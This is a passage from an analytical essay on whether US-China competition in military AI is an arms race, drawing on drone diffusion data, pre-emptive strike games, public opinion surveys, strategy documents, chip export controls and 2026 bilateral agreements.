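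Studies of diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology from country to country, come closer to testing the technological imperative because they include states with no obvious enemy. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data on which countries acquired drones. States with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek them. A country's technological capacity also strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated types. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones.

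These results give some support to each of the three explanations. Territorial disputes fit the action-reaction model because they involve a specific rival. Terrorism fits it less well, because a government that buys drones to hunt insurgents is seldom trying to match the insurgents' aircraft. The result for technological capacity is what the technological imperative would predict if states keep up wherever they can, but it would also appear if capable states had no fear of falling behind and simply found advanced drones easier to build. The difference between regime types suggests a role for domestic politics.

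Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and again found that regime type mattered as well as security threats. In the 2010s, China became a major exporter of armed drones and sold them to governments that the United States had turned down. A state that bought its first armed drone then may have wanted one for years, so the purchase date does not reliably show when it began to worry about being behind.

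Military AI will be harder to study in this way. Observers can photograph a drone, but targeting software can run on computers that an army already owns. Much of the recent statistical evidence therefore concerns what citizens think of military AI rather than which armed forces have adopted it.

### Experiments that separate fear from the wish to get ahead

Budgets mix the fear and temptation components together. In a laboratory, a researcher can remove the fear component and see whether people still attack.

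Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, devised a game for this purpose. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, describe that game and report a second version. In the original, two players each received 1,500 yen, and either could press a button within 60 seconds. If neither did, both kept their money. The player who pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could not hit back.

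A player who cared only about money had nothing to gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, but one who wanted to finish ahead did, because spending 100 yen to press the attack button gave a lead of 900 yen. When both players could press the button, about half did. In another version, only one player had a working button and so had no attack to fear, and only 1 of 26 such players pressed it.

This very large difference bears directly on whether people will pay to hold a rival back. Almost nobody did when the other player was harmless, but the sample is small. With 1 attack among 26 people, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 20 per cent. Another possible explanation is that players who secretly wanted to win attacked only when self-defence gave them an excuse, because robbing a helpless stranger looks bad, even to oneself.

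The 2017 experiment helps with this objection. Mifune and colleagues had 176 Japanese students play the two-sided game for lower stakes. Each student had 1,000 yen, and the victim of an attack lost 500. Only 34 students, or 19 per cent, attacked. Afterwards the students rated how satisfied they would be with each outcome. Of the attackers, 17 preferred mutual restraint to a successful attack, 12 liked the two equally and 5 preferred the attack. Attackers had also worried more that the other player would press the button first, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for everyone else. Mifune and colleagues conclude that most of the attacks came from fear. That is probably right, but the 12 indifferent attackers are hard to classify, and people who have just taken a stranger's money may not describe their reasons accurately.

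The lower attack rate fits the payoffs. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, each expects 950 yen in the 2013 game, while a player who holds back and is attacked gets 500. The fear component is therefore 450 yen, compared with only 200 yen in the 2017 game. The temptation component is −100 yen in both games, so a player interested only in money needs less confidence in the other's restraint to hold back in the 2017 game.

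| Game | Fear component | Temptation component | When restraint pays | Share who attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simunovic and colleagues, both can attack | 450 yen | −100 yen | If the other's restraint is at least 82% likely | About 50%; 30% in a second study |
| Simunovic and colleagues, only one can attack | None | −100 yen | Always | 4% |
| Mifune and colleagues, both can attack | 200 yen | −100 yen | If the other's restraint is at least 67% likely | 19% |
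| Halevy, comparison group | $1.00 | −$0.50 | If the other's restraint is at least 67% likely | 50% |

The last row shows that payoffs alone do not explain how often players attack. Players in a game run by Nir Halevy, a psychologist at Stanford, attacked more than twice as often as those in the 2017 Japanese experiment, although both games required the same confidence that the other player would hold back for restraint to be the better choice. The difference may have come from the country, the instructions or what the players expected of strangers.

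Chipman (2017) reports in *The Value of Hope* that Halevy, who was mostly interested in emotion, induced different feelings in his players before they decided whether to attack. Hopeful players attacked 31 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for fearful players, 51 per cent for happy players and 50 per cent for the comparison group. So making people feel frightened did not make them more aggressive. Halevy also found that a greater risk of being attacked led to more attacks. The two results are compatible because the fear component is a loss that a player expects, and a calm player can act on that expectation. A defence minister can likewise order a missile because he expects a loss without it, even if he does not feel anxious.

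### Real nations as opponents

The players were anonymous students who had no history with each other. Mifune and colleagues tried to create a mild sense of "us" and "them" by grouping them according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own. National rivalries might have a stronger effect than this grouping did.

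*War or Peace?* (2017) describes the same kind of game between 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students, who saw only the flag of their opponent's country. Chinese students attacked Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than Chinese opponents, and American opponents 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than Japanese opponents, and American opponents 11 points more often. American students made no distinction by nationality.

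Expectations account for part of this. Chinese students expected 34 per cent of Chinese players to attack them, compared with 45 per cent of Japanese players and 46 per cent of Americans. In all three countries, students who expected more attacks were more likely to press the button themselves.

The researchers then let attackers switch to a blue button, which cost both players the same small sum. Anyone who had pressed the first button only for protection should have been happy to switch, and in each country most attackers did. But 15 per cent of all the Chinese students stuck with the harmful button against Japanese opponents, and 24 per cent of all the Japanese students did so against Chinese opponents. Only one of 26 players attacked in the one-sided game, so these figures suggest a modest amount of real hostility on top of the fear. The comparison is rough, because the two measures differ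 and some players may simply have stayed with their earlier choice.

A second experiment in *War or Peace?* tried to change how Americans saw China by randomly assigning 127 adults to watch one of two CNN interviews, which presented economic ties with China as either good or bad for the United States. The negative interview made viewers angrier about China's rise, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Its effect on attacks is less certain. If the interviews had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. The interviews also featured different guests, and viewers found one more likeable. Even so, if a three-minute clip can change people's willingness to strike, leaders who describe a rivalry as zero-sum may help to make people act as though it were.

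Experiments with groups give less consistent results. *What Makes People Go to War?* reports that people attack pre-emptively, as well as retaliate, to protect their own group. In one experiment, Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found that players facing a threatening group felt intense fear and hope but were no more or less willing to strike first. These findings matter because governments decide in groups, although students who have just met are not much like a cabinet.

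### Surveys on autonomous weapons and military AI

None of these games involves weapons. Surveys have asked about weapons, although respondents risk nothing by answering. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. In *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter (2016) recalls that most respondents opposed them, including most of those in the armed forces.

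Michael Horowitz suspected that public support for autonomous weapons depended on the circumstances. In a 2016 experiment, he gave groups of respondents different information about the weapons and compared their answers with those of people who had received none. Support was higher when the weapons seemed more necessary, according to *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016). People were more favourable if they heard that the weapons would protect American troops or that others were developing them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report on one of his lectures in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News.

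Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives. He accepted that he had never described them as worse, and thought that doing so would probably have increased opposition. He used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country, but respondents who received no extra information opposed the weapons, much as in Carpenter's survey. This makes the direction of the effect fairly believable, though its size among Americans as a whole is less certain.

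Horowitz's result is good evidence that foreign programmes can make the public more willing to build a weapon it dislikes, but not of the reason. Someone who hears that others are developing autonomous weapons may fear an attack, think the technology is coming anyway, or want America to win. Later experiments have often tested other concerns. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, for instance, examines worries about accidents, responsibility and the indignity of death by machine, but not about a rival's progress.

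In *Beyond Killer Robots*, the largest recent survey on this subject, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous killing, and the survey took place in January 2026. People who thought AI was generally beneficial were the most supportive, and people with hawkish foreign policy views were also more supportive than others. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

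Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people were more likely to support it. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. That would be close to fear of falling behind, because being without a technology is worse when the technology is more dangerous. The survey can't confirm this explanation because it measured opinions without an experimental manipulation. People who follow AI news closely may simply be more willing to believe both that AI is dangerous and that armies need it.

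### From students to ministers

Ministers may not behave like students or survey respondents. They have intelligence services and advisers, they deal with the same rivals for years, and their mistakes can have far worse consequences than losing 1,000 yen. Halevy doubts that his results apply well to governments and armed forces, where established procedures may matter more than any individual's mood.

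Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, reviewed 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. If so, officials, like ordinary citizens, are probably more inclined to strike first when they expect an attack. But his review can't show how a cabinet would weigh that inclination against the budget, its allies and the next election.

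The games have a more serious limitation, which would remain even if generals played them. Pressing the button disarms the other player at once, whereas a new weapon takes years to build, leaves the rival free to respond and can be cancelled halfway. The games also have no technology that advances while the players wait, no allies who might make a discovery and no firms with something to sell. The results therefore support fear, rather than the wish to get ahead, as a reason for striking a named opponent first, but they do not test the technological imperative in the strict sense.

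A fairly inexpensive survey experiment could test the technological imperative. Researchers could tell some defence officials that a rival had built a new weapon, others that a close ally had built it, and others that the rival had tried and failed, then ask them all how much they would spend on the weapon. If the ally's success raised proposed spending as much as the rival's did, the officials would be comparing themselves with the most advanced technology, whoever has it. If the rival's failure raised proposed spending, they would be trying to extend a lead.

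## What the United States and China say and do about AI

The American and Chinese governments keep their files on AI closed, so evidence about their motives has to come from their public statements and what they have been willing to give up.

### What officials write in strategy papers

Stefka Schmid and three other researchers in Germany read 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union to see whether "arms race" was a fair description of the competition in AI, and published their article in the journal *Geopolitics* in 2025. They understood an arms race as a competition in which each state acts as a single unit, cares mainly about security, treats the technology as a weapon and expects to lose whatever its rival gains.

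The papers fitted this description poorly. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of the study by Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, reports that governments waver between zero-sum reasoning and the hope of mutual gain. American officials stressed leadership and tended to measure success by relative advantage, while EU officials wrote more about cooperation and fair competition. A 2018 paper from China's education ministry treats talent, patents and research results as assets in a contest between states. Officials on all three sides mixed security with economic growth and prestige, and usually described AI as a key technology for the whole economy. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from Schmid's research group PEASEC in Darmstadt, adds that governments had opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely used them.

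This wavering is some evidence against pure zero-sum rivalry, because a government that cared only about its position relative to its rival would have no reason to look for mutual gains. The evidence is weak, though, because many departments contribute to a strategy paper and foreign governments read it. The papers that Schmid and colleagues cite in their summary also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

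*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026), a later study, found a more competitive mood. It used government documents to reconstruct the stories that the United States, China and the EU each tell about what AI is, what the others are doing, and why they have to compete. The results support the expectation of an intensifying race between the United States and China, with the EU more of a bystander that hopes to write the rules. They also suggest that the pursuit of status may be driving the competition.

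The desire for status does not fit neatly under fear of falling behind or zero-sum rivalry. Only one country can be first, so a contest over rank is zero-sum. But a government may be content to be recognized as one of the leading powers, and several countries can have that recognition at once. Tirpitz wanted Britain to accept Germany as an equal, and the fleet he thought this required caused the friction between the two countries.

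### What leaders say in public

China's State Council published its *New Generation AI Development Plan* in July 2017. Under the plan, China would reach the world's advanced level in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become what is usually translated as the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan.

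American officials name China more often. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The White House declared at the start of its July 2025 action plan that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". According to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 and insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

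Other American statements are about the harm of being second, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that a country behind in AI would fall behind everywhere. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what people intend.

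Officials' talk of dominance or enslavement is better evidence of how they see the stakes than of whether they are motivated by the temptation to dominate or the fear of being enslaved. Anyone who believed that the winner would take everything, as in the zero-sum game, would feel both equally. Such statements are, however, evidence against the technological imperative in the strict sense, because the speakers seldom worry that an ally or a firm in a neutral country might get ahead.

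Chinese officials have their own fears about AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the country's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned in September 2026 that AI could serve as a tool of "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten the country's political security. This fear is mostly about the Communist Party's hold on power. Better Chinese models would not remove it, since people in China could use those models against the party too.

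### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion that Rendall and colleagues quote. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made this case in a 2025 article for The Wire China.

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods probably couldn't reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. They wanted firms throughout the economy to use AI, so that China could rely less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and concluded that the race to AGI was among American companies.

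Later Chinese plans mostly support this reading. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint for spreading AI through industry, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes one cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine that matches human thought. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to Beijing's policies and to constraints on the industry.

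Those constraints are a problem for the argument, because they make it hard to tell whether China does not want to race or cannot afford to. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so a strategy based on cheap, widely used models makes sense for them whatever they would prefer to do. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

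Chinese firms have also become more ambitious since 2025. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes developers trying to close the gap with American companies in self-improving AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

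The Communist Party has begun to discuss superintelligence too. On 16 November 2026, its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. If the party takes the danger seriously, it has more reason to seek limits on AI, but it may also come to believe that the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

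States can keep programmes secret, so the lack of a visible one does not prove that none exists. In January 1950 Truman's advisers had no firm evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb project, although one existed. A project on the scale of the largest American data centres would be harder to hide, because satellites can photograph buildings and power lines. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore persuasive about the Chinese state up to 2025 and less so about Chinese firms since then. It also concerns only superintelligence, and China could ignore that goal and still compete hard in drones, targeting software and chips.

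If he is right, Americans have made the same mistake as the Admiralty in 1909 and American missile analysts in the late 1950s, who assumed that a rival was building as fast as it could.

### Who benefits from the story of a race

American technology firms have used the Chinese threat to ask for many things. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would help China take the lead.

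Companies with opposite interests both appeal to the rivalry with China. Anthropic, which develops AI models and does not sell chips, wants tight limits on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The domestic structure model predicts that each firm will choose the comparison with the rival that supports its own programme.

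A firm that profits from a warning can still be right. Vickers stood to gain from new battleship orders in 1909, and Trevor Dawson of Vickers was right that work had begun in Danzig. Transformer's article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm his view. The article is good evidence that firms spread and exploited the fear of China, but weaker evidence that officials would not have been afraid without them, since China's 2017 plan was public and its army was modernising.

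### Military spending and the definition of an arms race

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He accepted that the United States and China met some of Wallace's conditions, since they had roughly comparable capabilities and each made policy with the other in mind, but he argued that spending was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI-related research in the American defence budget for fiscal year 2020, less than 1% of the total.

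More recent figures are larger but hard to compare, because budget officials count different things.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the Pentagon's budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Research related to AI, as estimated by Bloomberg Government | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2021 | The Pentagon's request for AI | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| 2024 | The Pentagon's request for AI | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
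| 2026 | The Pentagon's request for drones and other autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 1.4% |

The requests for 2021 and 2024 imply growth of about 31 per cent a year before inflation. That exceeds the 10 per cent that Wallace associated with arms races, but his threshold applies to a country's whole defence budget. Doubling the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems would have raised the Pentagon's total by only 1.4 per cent. States could therefore compete intensely in software and rarely meet Wallace's threshold, so his definition may suit battleships better than AI.

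Growth in total American defence spending has moved closer to Wallace's threshold for an arms race since Scharre wrote. For fiscal year 2026 the White House requested $1.01 trillion for national defence, about 13 per cent more than the year before, or roughly 10 per cent after inflation. In January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, while inflation was low. This growth is above the 4 to 5 per cent that Wallace considered normal but below his threshold, though foreign analysts think China spends more than it announces.

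Wallace required abnormal growth on both sides, and most of the American increase would go to things other than AI. So Scharre's conclusion still holds under his own definition, but by a smaller margin than in 2021.

Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he was especially worried about speed. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make battlefield decisions and the machines decided faster than humans, even if badly. His question was about the fear component, the loss from holding back when rivals do not. If both sides automate, neither gains an advantage and both have less control over a war.

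Haste can also make weapons less reliable. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect around the rotors. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. Domestic pressures can therefore lead to the same shortcuts as fear of a rival.

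### The programmes and where the technology comes from

American programmes are often explicit responses to China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme, promising thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon was responding to the size of China's forces rather than to its AI. In the action-reaction model, states often respond to a rival's forces with a different kind of weapon.

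The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. A permanent command can outlast the threat that justified it, because its officers will have budgets and careers to protect. The planned command may also simply be a sensible way to organise weapons that have proved effective in Ukraine.

Chinese military programmes are harder to follow. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI helps to find targets and direct forces. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This was of the same order as the Pentagon's requests at about that time. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, nevertheless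 warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI.

In both countries, civilian firms supply most of the technology. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that private companies founded after 2010 supplied much of the Chinese equipment. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, largely to adapt models they had built for civilian customers. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI was about as much as the Pentagon requested for all autonomous systems in 2026.

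Companies advance the technology to win customers, and armed forces have to decide what to do with the results, which is very close to what Buzan described in 1987. Bennett School (2026) compares AI with electricity and telecommunications, which also spread through whole economies. Countries outside the rivalry feel the pressure too. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence spending and the wish for technological independence may soon challenge the assumption that no other country can catch up with the United States and China.

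Reppy's objection to Buzan also applies here, because the American and Chinese governments both promote civilian AI. Washington has removed regulations and sped up the approval of data centres in the name of beating China, and Beijing has provided money and computing power for the use of AI in industry. Some of the pressure that their armed forces feel from civilian technology therefore results from the rivalry itself.

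### How far behind China is, and whether the United States has slowed

Estimates of the American lead vary greatly depending on what is compared. VandeHei puts the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. The gap in chips looks wider, since he describes Huawei as far behind Nvidia despite help from the Chinese state. Electricity is not an obstacle for China, and he cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the country will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

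The United States has not slowed down since learning that it is ahead. American firms are still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the government is encouraging them. Under the second of the four tests, this is evidence that fear of China is not the only motive.

But the lead may be less secure than it looks. Arbel and Tokson point out that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them. If a rival can catch up in months with less money and fewer advanced chips,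 a leader that fears being overtaken has good reason not to slow down.

American companies also compete with each other. OpenAI would probably keep building even if every Chinese laboratory closed, because Google and Anthropic would still compete for its customers. The pace of civilian AI is therefore poor evidence of the government's motive, and government decisions that hurt American companies are better evidence.

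### Chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. These controls are the strongest evidence of rivalry, because they cost American companies sales in order to slow China. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Before 1914, by contrast, Britain seems to have let a Sheffield firm sell a forging press to Krupp, the German arms maker.

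The technological imperative in the strict sense cannot explain the controls, because slowing China doesn't stop technology from advancing elsewhere. Domestic pressure is also a poor explanation, at least for the early controls, because they hurt one of America's most valuable industries.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal fits a zero-sum rivalry better than it fits a fear of falling behind, which a safe margin would satisfy.

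Even a large lead in AI may not feel safe. Transformer reports that the chip controls came partly from a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Officials who believed this would try to hold China back even if they had no wish to dominate anyone. There is also the simpler fear of equipping a potential enemy, since advanced chips can help an army design weapons and find targets.

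The timing gives some support to the reply. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, warned that the United States was unprepared for China's progress and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Officials who acted on that advice a year later thought the gap was closing, which is one of two signs that would point to fear. The other would be a willingness to lift the controls in return for a limit on AI that both sides could verify, but the United States has never offered this.

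### The H200 and the fight over what winning means

The Trump administration loosened the controls before tightening them again. It let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in the summer of 2025. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed. The American government would receive a quarter of the proceeds. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently.

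Selling chips to China could also be a different way of competing. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own. He defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". On this view, selling chips keeps China dependent and denies Huawei customers. Nvidia also wanted to sell them. Biden and Trump faced the same China and much the same technology but drew opposite conclusions about whether selling a chip helped or hurt, and much of the difference seems to come from whom each president listened to.

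China has bought few of the H200 chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own supply, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind". If China feared only falling behind in AI, it would have bought every H200 it could get. It seems to be accepting slower progress now so that the United States cannot cut it off later. China too is giving something up because of its rival, but its aim is to become independent rather than to harm the other side.

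China also has export controls. It dominates the refining of 19 of the 20 minerals VandeHei lists as essential to AI and related technology, and has restricted exports of about half of them. He believes China wants to slow the United States down. But in November 2025, as part of a trade truce, Beijing suspended its widest new restrictions for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that had extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. Both governments were using these measures at least partly as bargaining chips, since neither would have suspended them so readily if its only aim had been to weaken the other.

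### The rule on remote access

The chip controls had left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions, not as a new policy.

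Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Citing the risk of smuggling, the bureau also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. American suppliers and friendly countries will therefore bear some of the burden of these controls.

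Judged by its timing, the new rule looks more like rivalry than the original controls did. The administration tightened the restrictions even though Bessent thought China's chip industry was many years behind. But he also said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, so he may have been thinking of the much smaller gap between models. Domestic politics probably influenced the date too. The administration was dealing with a scandal over Nvidia, and lawyers expected Congress to examine closely how chips were reaching China.

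The chip controls show that the United States will accept losses to slow China down, but not that it would refuse a deal that made both countries safer. Fear of what China might do with advanced AI could explain most of the policy, but Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead is hard to explain without some rivalry as well.

### The limits that both governments have accepted

The two governments agreed on a few modest steps in the autumn of 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, they decided to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

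Trump and Xi were further apart on regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Huntington would not have been surprised, since a country that is behind gains more from a limit on everyone than the leading country does. Xi's position therefore does not prove that China is acting only out of fear. Trump's position does not prove that the United States wants to dominate either, because a leading country that cannot check what its rival is doing has reason to avoid a limit.

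Neither agreement has required either side to give up much so far, because a hotline does not slow research and few leaders want a machine to start a war without their approval. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip rule, among other things, to test how long the improvement in relations lasts.

The Shenzhen promise about human control would also be very hard to verify. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's missile defences from space because the radars were enormous. But an officer who approves every target a computer suggests looks much the same to an observer as one who thinks carefully about each. In this respect the promise is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which is also hard to verify.

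## What each explanation implies for AI policy between great powers

A policy that calms one kind of competitor can encourage another, so the three explanations lead to different advice about AI.

If a state fears a particular rival, the rival can slow the competition by reducing what the state would lose by holding back alone. Inspectors help because they can warn the state of a breakthrough in time for it to respond. A promise to share results also helps. In the first stag hunt, a state that held back alone got a payoff of 0, so it would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 2/3 likely to do the same. If sharing raised that payoff to 1, a likelihood of 1/2 would be enough.

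Limiting one rival does little for a state that fears falling behind the technological frontier, because other countries can still pull ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Assured access to the technology would help such a state more, since a country that can reliably buy the best models and chips doesn't have to make them. But the buyer has to trust the supplier. China has ordered few H200 chips, apparently because Washington could cut off the supply again.

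Reassurance won't persuade a government in a zero-sum rivalry to hold back, but a threat might. In the zero-sum game, building is worth 3 units more than holding back, whatever the rival does. If the rival could inflict a loss of 4 units on any state that built, holding back would become the better choice. The threat works by giving both sides something to lose, so the contest is no longer purely zero-sum.

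If the pressure to develop military AI comes from a country's own laboratories, firms and armed services, an agreement with a foreign government does not remove the source of that pressure, and the remedy is domestic.

Governments have to choose a policy without being sure of the other side's motive. American threats could make China race harder if it is acting out of fear, while American concessions could help it overtake the United States if it is acting out of ambition. A limit that both sides can check does less harm if a government has misjudged its rival's motive, provided that each side could resume work quickly after catching the other cheating.

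### The case for seeking a lead

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known argument for racing. He expected superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and feared that an authoritarian government would use that advantage to make its rule permanent. If he is right on both counts, coming second would be an irreversible disaster.

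He also argued that a lead would make AI safer. A country well ahead of its rival can stop to fix a dangerous fault, which would be too risky if the two were level. In his words, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could use part of its lead for safety research at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the claim that a lead allows more caution, because in it, a leader that can see its rival's progress takes more care the further ahead it is.

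Chip controls fit the argument better than a sprint. By slowing its rival, a country can extend its lead without losing the testing time it would give up by working faster. The American advantage is also largest in computing power. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, estimates in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. He warns that selling China high-end chips could help its companies spread slightly less advanced but cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines and factories.

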